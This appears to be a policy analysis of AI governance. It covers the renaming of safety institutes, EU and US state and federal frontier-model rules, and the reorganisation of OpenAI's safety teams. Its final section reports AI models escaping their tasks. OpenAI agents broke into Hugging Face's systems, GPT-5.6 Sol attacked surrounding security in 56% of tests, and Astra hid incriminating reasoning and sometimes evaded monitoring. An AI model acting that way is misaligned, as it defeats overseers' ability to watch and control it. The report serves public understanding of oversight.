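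The centre's work continued under the new vocabulary. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's draft advice on uplift, which was already a central concern in 2023. The centre has also issued practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of "Super Intelligence". That subject seems closer to loss of control than to any of the three risks in the mandate, so the centre's work may have grown without a change to the official list.

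This renaming is the closest case to a controlled test of whether a name affects an agency's work. The central term changed while the government, agency and mandate stayed the same, and there is so far no sign that this changed the work. The test is limited, however, because "Super Intelligence" doesn't sort risks into different groups the way "security" might.

The term "super intelligence" could still acquire legal force. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, and Wiley expects any new definition to affect the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond, who works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues for a much narrower meaning. He uses the term for persistent, goal-directed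 agents that exceed human experts in several respects. If Congress adopted something like Hammond's definition, NIST might have to concentrate on such agents and leave simpler systems, including most hiring software, to someone else.

### What the Associated Press found

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press published an investigation of the American centre, carried by ABC News. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, described informal reporting to the White House. The centre had also lost staff, had no permanent director and no longer published its research.

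In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director of CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

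Critics of the reporting arrangement worried that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The centre already had little influence. According to Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, it played only a minor part when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

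The centre stopped publishing reports on its model reviews in June 2026, a year after it took its second name and three months before it took its third. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to pause these reports while agencies carried out Trump's June order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, linked the pause to the order in a letter that his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He noted that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The agency's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

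The pause probably had exceptions. GLM-5.2 came out only on 16 June, and by late November NIST was displaying the centre's assessment of it. A report on a Chinese model's weaknesses would not embarrass any American company, and Budd himself praised the centre for showing how Chinese models compared with American ones. But one assessment is not enough to show that officials deliberately treated foreign models differently.

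The British institute, which has "Security" in its title, continued to publish, while the American body, which has "Standards and Innovation" in its title, stopped releasing most of its model reviews. Securitization theory predicts secrecy and a larger role for intelligence agencies, but if the names had been responsible, one would have expected these changes in London.

### The summits and the international network

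The word "safety" also disappeared from the titles of international meetings. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, South Korea the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Each host chose its own title and programme, so the titles reflect what each government wanted to discuss. They are weak evidence that the first change of title caused later meetings to change subject.

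Governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit, and it first met in San Francisco that November, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The old name would have been awkward once the British and American members had both stopped calling themselves safety institutes, although Canada's still does. Under its new name, the network has published key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems. Governments can cooperate on measurement even if some worry more about loss of control and others about Chinese competition.

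### Separating the name from the government

Institutes often changed names soon after a change of government, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The table lists five moments when an institute's name, government or work changed.

| Date and country | New name? | New government? | Change in the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, UK | Yes | No | Work on public-sector uses of AI stays in the department |
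| February 2025, UK | Yes | Seven months earlier | New crime team; bias excluded; alignment research continues |
| June 2025, US | Yes | Over four months earlier | More work on foreign models; testing continues |
| June 2026, US | No | No | Most public reports on models stop |
| September 2026, US | Yes | No | No change attributable to the name |

The halt in publications was arguably the largest change, but it did not involve a new name. The work did not visibly change under the most radical new name. In the other cases, officials announced new tasks along with the name, but they could have given the same tasks to a body called a safety institute. For example, Britain's criminal misuse team would have fitted the old remit, which already covered crime.

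The American change of government may explain the exclusion of bias better than the British one. Labour had run the British institute for seven months without announcing such a limit. Kyle announced it less than four weeks after Trump took office, in the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. His mention of free speech also suggests American influence. The institute's main lists of risks hadn't included free speech, but they had included misinformation, a focus of Republican complaints about censorship. Lutnick also complained of censorship four months later. The British government may have wanted to protect the institute's cooperation with Washington, but the timing is the only public evidence of this.

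Overall, the American record favours the view that interests and institutions set priorities. The centre lost a director because of a president's hostility to one company, and an order that favoured security agencies led to the halt in its reports. In Britain, the institute kept working on weapons, hacking and loss of control after it was renamed, which fits the view that officials were responding to the risks. Framing explains less than the critics feared, though a name may gradually affect who applies for jobs or which departments offer to help.

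Lists of the British institute's staff by team for January 2025 and January 2026 would show whether anyone had been working on bias and where those people went. Emails between Kyle's office and the institute from that winter might show who asked for the exclusion. The most useful evidence about the American centre would be the unreleased reports it has completed since June 2026. If they cover misalignment as well as weapons and hacking, its staff have been working on more than their mandate suggests.

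## Regulating uses or regulating frontier models

A government can rename an institute without changing its work, but the drafters of a law have to specify what it applies to. Most AI laws apply either to uses or to models. A use-based law covers AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring or policing. A model-based law covers the model itself, usually because it is very large or very capable, regardless of how it is used.

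The choice between regulating uses and regulating frontier models largely determines who has duties, when those duties begin and what evidence they produce. A law on hiring software might require an employer and its supplier to compare how often the software rejects men and women. A law on frontier models might require a developer to test, before release, whether its model helps people make weapons. Organizations covered by one law have no reason to collect the evidence the other requires, so a regulator with only one of these laws will know very little about the kind of harm the other covers.

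Each type of law also misses some cases. A small firm can train a biased hiring program on an ordinary laptop, and the program will be far too small for any frontier-model law to cover. Laws that regulate specific uses don't apply when a man at home asks a chatbot how to make a virus more contagious, because his purpose isn't on any regulator's list.

### The EU's two structures

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 was almost entirely use-based. It treated AI much as European law treats lifts and toys, and set the duties by what the supplier intended the product to do:

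- *Prohibited uses*, such as social scoring by public authorities
- *High-risk uses*, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, with duties to manage risks, check data and provide human oversight
- *Uses that require openness*, such as chatbots, whose users must know that they are dealing with a machine
- *Everything else*, with no new duties

A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because it has no single intended purpose. The company that trains it may never learn that a customer has turned it into a hiring tool, and the customer can't inspect how the company trained it. Member states had begun discussing this problem before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made it obvious.

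In 2023 the negotiators added a second set of rules, for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of these models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect young European companies. The European Parliament wanted binding rules. The December deal gave every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties, which GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* lists as documentation, copyright and openness about training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

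The law presumes that a model belongs in this more heavily regulated class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example because very many businesses use it.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply, is more specific. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have to assess discrimination only if they identify it as one of these.

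### Which European rules apply now

The use tiers came first in the proposal, but the frontier rules have overtaken them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the preferred first step, with these powers in reserve.

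The duties for high-risk AI used in hiring were due to take effect on the same day. In July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, attributes the delay to missing technical standards and guidance, and to the Commission's wish to make Europe more competitive. Several governments hadn't yet appointed the authorities meant to supervise these systems.

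The amendment did add one present harm. In May 2026 a Commission review had found a possible gap in the law on AI that generates child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people without their consent. The Omnibus banned such systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than seven months after the review. A list of uses can therefore grow quickly when the harm is easy to describe and hardly anyone will defend it.

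The Omnibus treats bias more cautiously. It lets providers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It states that they do not have to do so for systems outside the high-risk class.

### What a computing threshold measures

Training a model consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications. For most language models, a common approximation is

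training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

This model would exceed the European threshold but not the 10^26 used in American laws. Doubling its parameters would raise its training compute to 1.2 × 10^26, above both.

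Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a temporary threshold of 10^26 training operations, above which developers had to report to the Commerce Department. No publicly known model had reached it. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Its drafters evidently didn't think that training compute measured danger equally well in every field.

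| Law | Threshold in training operations | Further condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Provider can contest it; Commission can designate smaller models | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
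| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue condition like California's | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

The main attraction of a computing threshold is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. An ability to design pathogens can be tested only once there is a model to test. The main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today could then be matched in four years with

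1.2 × 10^26 ÷ 2^4 = 7.5 × 10^24 operations

and the new model would fall below every general threshold in the table while being just as dangerous. Legislators can lower the number, but then they bring in many harmless models as well. Later gains may also come from letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which doesn't count as training at all.

### California and New York

SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and an annual outside audit. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

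A year to the day after vetoing that bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. It kept the bill's computing threshold and focus on catastrophe but replaced most of its duties with disclosure requirements. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and a violation can cost up to $1 million.

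SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if the harm reaches the scale that OpenAI's legal framework uses (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses) and the incident involves one of a few kinds of behaviour by the model. These include giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon and evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack qualifies only when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs every step of an attack and the model just finds the security flaws, that part of the definition probably doesn't apply, although the damage could be the same.

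New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that it be amended. The amendments, made in 2026, removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. New York's law still differs in giving developers only 72 hours to report an incident and in creating an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

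Both laws leave out a good deal that alarmed people in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported that the state laws did not capture what had happened. In California, this is because losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which breaking into a company's servers normally does not.

### Colorado's smaller law on decisions

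Colorado chose to regulate uses of AI. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered systems that played a substantial part in "consequential" decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters. Developers and the businesses using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the businesses would also have had to assess each system's impact.

The law never took effect. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law still covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, but drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. Businesses that use such a system will have to tell people so, explain any decision that goes against someone, and let that person correct wrong data and ask for human review.

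A rejected applicant will therefore learn more about her own case than she does now. But nobody will have to check whether the system rejects people like her too often, and she can't tell from a single explanation. Officials are likely to find more individual errors, which will produce complaints, than small biases spread over 10,000 applications, which may not produce any.

State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws and list the "onerous" ones. The law firm Jenner & Block named Colorado and California as the most likely targets in its analysis, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may make legislators more cautious.

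### Executive Order 14409 and its classified threshold

Trump's order of June 2026 applies to models based on their capabilities rather than their uses or size. A model is "covered" only if the NSA's director decides that it has advanced cyber capabilities. Officials design the tests and set the threshold, and both are classified. A developer that agrees to a review of up to 30 days also helps choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

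The order as written would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was poor at hacking. The Commerce Department's testing centre could still examine such a model under its own voluntary agreements.

Reports suggest that the order has been less clear in practice. A White House official said the framework for developers was complete by the deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House presented it to companies on 4 August but didn't let them photograph or scan it, so they have been working largely from memory. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. One source described the definition as relying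 on companies to understand what the government meant.

If these accounts are right, the working definition is broader than the order because "national security risks" could include biological weapons, but narrower because it excludes models whose weights anyone can download, however capable they are at hacking. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that officials were considering an extension to such models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the White House had still not published the framework by 13 October.

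During the review, reportedly, few employees may use the model, and the government must store it securely and log everyone who has access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This avoids testing unfinished versions, but it also means the framework wouldn't normally cover a model that breaks into another company's systems during training, as OpenAI's did. The framework has no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

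Observers disagree about whether the arrangement is voluntary in practice. The order rules out mandatory licensing, in a clause that David Sacks had pushed for, and Just Security notes that it invokes no statute that could support a licensing scheme. But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing. That think tank generally opposes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

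Their argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies. A developer that has seen the government take a competitor's model off the market will think carefully before refusing a request. The argument applies less to the order itself, because the power to compel came from export law, which the Commerce Department could have used even if Trump had signed nothing in June.

### One model under eight sets of rules

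Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $3 billion trains a closed model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million. A software firm builds a recruitment tool on it, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to rank applicants in Lyon and Denver. A student asks the same model about viruses, and a security consultant has it search a client's programs for flaws. The model is very good at all three tasks.

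The table shows what each set of rules requires, or would have required, because of each ability. "None" means no duty under that particular law.

| Rules | Screens job applicants | Answers biology questions | Finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU use tiers (hiring duties from December 2027) | Software firm manages risks and checks data; supermarket provides oversight and informs applicants | None | None |
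| EU rules for models with systemic risk (enforced since August 2026) | Developer documents the model; bias is not a named risk | Developer assesses and reduces CBRN risk | Developer assesses and reduces cyber risk |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Guidance for employers | Developer reports test results | Developer reports test results |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | None | Reasonable care, shutdown ability, audit | The same, for attacks on critical infrastructure |
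| SB 53 (in force) | None | Published framework covers help with weapons | Framework covers attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | None | None |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | None | None under the order's text | Possible designation and up to 30 days' government access |

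Only the EU has rules for all three abilities, and it needs both of its structures to cover them. The duties that would help the applicant in Lyon most don't apply until December 2027. Until then, she has to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws, which apply to employers whether or not they use AI. Hacking is also still illegal where the last column lists "none".

Small changes to the example affect which of these laws apply. If the developer had trained the model with 6 × 10^25 operations, California's and New York's duties would not apply, although the model might hack just as well. If the developer had published the weights, the model would reportedly fall outside the federal framework but remain under the EU's rules, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't extend to those with systemic risk. If the supermarket switched to a simple program trained on its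 own past hiring decisions, no frontier-model duties would apply, but applicants would face the same danger or a worse one.

Under the Omnibus, supervision also depends on who built the recruitment tool. The Commission's AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model if the model's developer or another company in its group built the tool. A national authority supervises a tool built by an independent software firm, but some countries still had no such authority in the summer of 2026.

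### Arguments for regulating uses

Newsom made a well-known case for regulating uses when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model but not to any smaller, specialised model that was just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security".

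He was right about small models. The fraud-scoring system that contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families, was tiny by the standards of modern AI. A law about uses would cover such a system and place duties on people who can see what happens to the families.

But use-based laws depend on someone openly adopting AI for a known purpose. A bank will register its credit-scoring system if the law requires it, while a person planning an attack won't register their use of AI. In that case, the developer may be the only law-abiding party able to prevent the harm. If someone has stolen the model's weights, even the developer can do little, so the useful duties are those that applied before release.

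Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 also weakens his argument about size. The law has the same 10^26 threshold and still applies regardless of whether a model is used for hiring or for writing poetry. Its lighter duties address his complaint about burdening harmless functions, since a large company can easily publish a framework, but not his complaint that smaller models might be equally dangerous. The law requires California's technology department to review its definitions every year, starting in 2027, so the state may still change the threshold.

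### Arguments for regulating models

A frontier model can have millions of users and thousands of businesses building on it. Having the developer test for dangerous abilities once takes far less work than having each of those businesses do it, and most of them wouldn't know how. Testing at the developer also lets officials act before anyone has been hurt, which matters most for irreversible harms. Rules on frontier models apply to only a handful of companies, which may be one reason the EU's model rules were ready for enforcement before its rules on AI in hiring.

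Critics reply that a developer can't foresee everything its customers will do. The company in the example could test its model and find no bias, but the software firm could then introduce it by telling the model to prefer applicants without employment gaps, which would count against many mothers. Only someone looking at the finished tool would notice. This is a strong argument for having use-based duties as well, but it does little to justify exempting the developer, since the supermarket can't test whether the model would help someone with pathogens.

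### Arguments for regulating tested capability

In principle, Trump's order improves on both approaches. It measures a dangerous ability directly, so it could cover a small model that hacks well and exclude a large one that can't. Classifying the tests also has a reasonable purpose. If they were public, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and attackers might learn which abilities worry the NSA most. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* welcomed the classified tests as a foundation for managing other frontier risks later, although the order is about cybersecurity.

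Secrecy also means that hardly anyone can tell whether the tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already work with classified material and don't take the developers' money, so they could find errors in the tests without making them public. But this wouldn't help the public judge whether cyber was the right thing to test.

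The reported exclusion of open models is harder to defend. According to the British report of November 2026 on AI-assisted attacks, attackers were using cheap open models, among other tools. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says that a scheme for cooperation before release was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. That is a fair point about Chinese companies, which have little reason to cooperate with the NSA. But it doesn't explain why an American company should be able to avoid review by publishing its model's weights, after which nobody can withdraw the model.

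The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. Representative Lori Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would instead put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework, according to Fortune (2026). Moving the work from the NSA to a civilian agency might widen the list of harms considered, since that agency would have less reason to concentrate on cyberattacks.

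### How the objects were chosen

In several of these cases, political opposition weakened the duties a law imposed but didn't change what it regulated. California's SB 53 has weaker duties than SB 1047 but keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. New York dropped its prohibition but still regulates frontier models. Colorado dropped its duty of care but still regulates important decisions about people, and the EU postponed its hiring rules but kept hiring on its list of high-risk uses. Trump's order also kept its cyber definition after a dispute cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

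This suggests that interests had more influence over how strict a law was than over which harms it covered. Changing what a law covers means rewriting all of it, whereas deleting a duty or moving a date takes a few lines, so opponents may have chosen the easier change. The federal framework's exclusion of open models is an exception, and it shows that coverage can also change when officials write the rules in private.

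The risk-driven view best explains when legislators and officials adopted new targets for regulation. The EU added general-purpose models mainly after ChatGPT, and the cyber threshold followed Mythos. Institutions help explain which targets legislators and officials chose. The Commission, which had decades of experience with product safety, wrote a product-safety law, while security agencies wrote an order around a classified test.

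Framing matters more here than it did for the renamed institutes because a legal definition, unlike a title, is binding. Once the order defines "covered" models by their skill at hacking, a model's skill at virology can't trigger a review, however worrying the evidence becomes. Officials can amend the definition, though, and the EU has shown that it can add a harm within months.

The contents of the classified benchmark would help to test this account. If officials have added biological tasks since June, as the phrase "national security risks" might allow, the definition has constrained them less than its wording suggests. If they still exclude biology even as the evidence on biological uplift grows, the category is limiting what they test. In Europe, the hiring rules are due to apply from December 2027. Comparing the staff, tests and fines devoted to each structure after that date would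 show whether the frontier rules have gained a lasting advantage by starting earlier.

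## How risk categories shaped safety teams at AI developers

A company can rewrite its risk categories much faster than a parliament can amend a law, and it can also reassign the people who apply them. OpenAI has closed or reorganized several safety teams since 2023. Only one of them worked from a list of risk categories with tests and thresholds, so the company's history offers some evidence of whether managers create teams because of risk categories or for other reasons.

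### From a category to a release decision

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a category such as cyber capability can hold back a product in six steps:

1. Staff write a threat model for the capability.
2. They set two thresholds. A model rated High makes an existing danger much worse, and a model rated Critical creates a new kind of danger.
3. Before release, they run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, since an attacker might get round the refusals. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model has reached a threshold.
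4. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies.
5. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff report on their safeguards, and the group judges whether these reduce the risk enough.
6. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

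OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model it rates High, and also during development for one it rates Critical. It may lower these requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and keeps stronger safeguards than the rival.

The category also influences which safeguards staff build. At the High level, the framework's guidelines for biology call for protection against malicious users, while those for cyber also call for protection against a misaligned model. A separate provision partly addresses this omission for biology by calling for a report on misalignment whenever a model is rated High in any tracked category.

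### Four teams at OpenAI

| Team | Period | Subject | Thresholds that could delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Controlling AI much smarter than people | No |
| Preparedness | From October 2023; its present status is disputed | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Yes |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Whether OpenAI and society were prepared for very capable AI | No |
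| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | No |

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to work out how to keep AI under control once it was much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran its alignment research, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years.

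This was less generous than it sounded, because the company was growing. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 units three years later. Even if the team could use its full share all at once, it would have

20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

of the later total. The team apparently didn't get even the promised amount. Kahn (2024), in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported from unnamed sources that managers repeatedly turned down its requests and that it never came close to its share.

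Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's complaint about the company's priorities. The team had a memorable category, famous leaders and a public promise of resources, so on the framing view it should have done well. It may have failed for a more personal reason, since Sutskever had joined the board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. But the team also had no formal way to delay a product if it didn't get what it needed.

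OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, together with the framework the team was to run. The risk categories were already in use, as outside experts had tested GPT-4 for help with weapons and hacking more than a year earlier. OpenAI set the thresholds for these categories after it had formed the team.

The work, including the tests, then continued through several changes of leader. Palazzolo reported in 2024, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, that the company had moved Aleksander Mądry, who set up the team, to a different research role. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team. Over the same period, the company rated models High for the first time.

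OpenAI's AGI Readiness team was named after artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the work people do. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving. Brundage wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and the company moved his staff to other teams. Readiness would have been hard to turn into a threshold because it depends more on the whole company and on governments than on any one model.

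OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had little in common with Superalignment apart from the word "alignment", although TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes it as a successor. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman announced the team on the day his chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said she was leaving. When OpenAI closed it in early 2026, its seven employees moved to other teams and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

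All three teams without thresholds have closed, while the work of the one with thresholds continues. This fits the idea that a category protects work once a release depends on it. But four teams are too few to prove that, and two of the teams closed after their leaders had left. Managers might well have closed a small policy team after its leader left, even if the team had run tests.

### The reorganisation of summer 2026

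In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, who became Vice President of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and reassigned its areas of work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. Its statement, printed in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), listed research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the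 team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report, and that Scandinaro had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

In both accounts, separate people now lead each subject, so the dispute is mostly about whether they still form one team. That would depend on whether they share a budget and staff, and on who combines their findings before a launch. OpenAI hasn't published these details or the leaders' names.

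The three subjects exactly match the categories that OpenAI had tracked since April 2025, fifteen months before the reorganisation. This is the clearest case of a developer's risk categories becoming the structure of its teams. The categories explain how OpenAI divided the work, but not why it reorganised that summer. Business pressure may have been the reason. OpenAI reportedly called the change streamlining. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had been telling staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

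Misalignment is harder to find on OpenAI's new organisation chart. The company has other teams for it, but Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

### Astra's rating and the unfinished rewrite

In August, soon after the new arrangement began, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development because the model might warrant a Critical rating for cyber.

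The cyber rating also led to considerable work on misalignment. OpenAI decided it had to guard against Astra attacking systems on its own as well as against criminals using it. Because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test, researchers gave models the hardest tasks from that test to see whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The same announcement reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol.

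Alignment researchers therefore got some of their influence over this release through a category usually associated with misuse, but that influence was limited. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra went on sale on 3 September, OpenAI admits that the model was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. No tracked category covers this ability, so it could affect the release decision only as a possible weakness in safeguards against some other danger. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. That is a fair reason to release it, but its ability to evade monitoring still makes monitoring a less reliable safeguard.

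In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. It had not done so by 18 August 2026, when Astra was already close to that threshold and the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios dated most of the text to 2023, although OpenAI had changed its categories and criteria in 2025.

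Part of the problem was that the framework's tests focused on models about to be released. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems because it had underestimated the model, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. This rule depends on a model's general ability and applies whether the task is hacking, biology or bookkeeping. If an alert suggests a serious breach, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to stop the activity.

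OpenAI still hadn't finished rewriting its framework that autumn, though the work the new version was supposed to govern had resumed. The company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and released Astra under the old framework six days later. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes current safeguards for research, internal use and public release but doesn't replace the framework.

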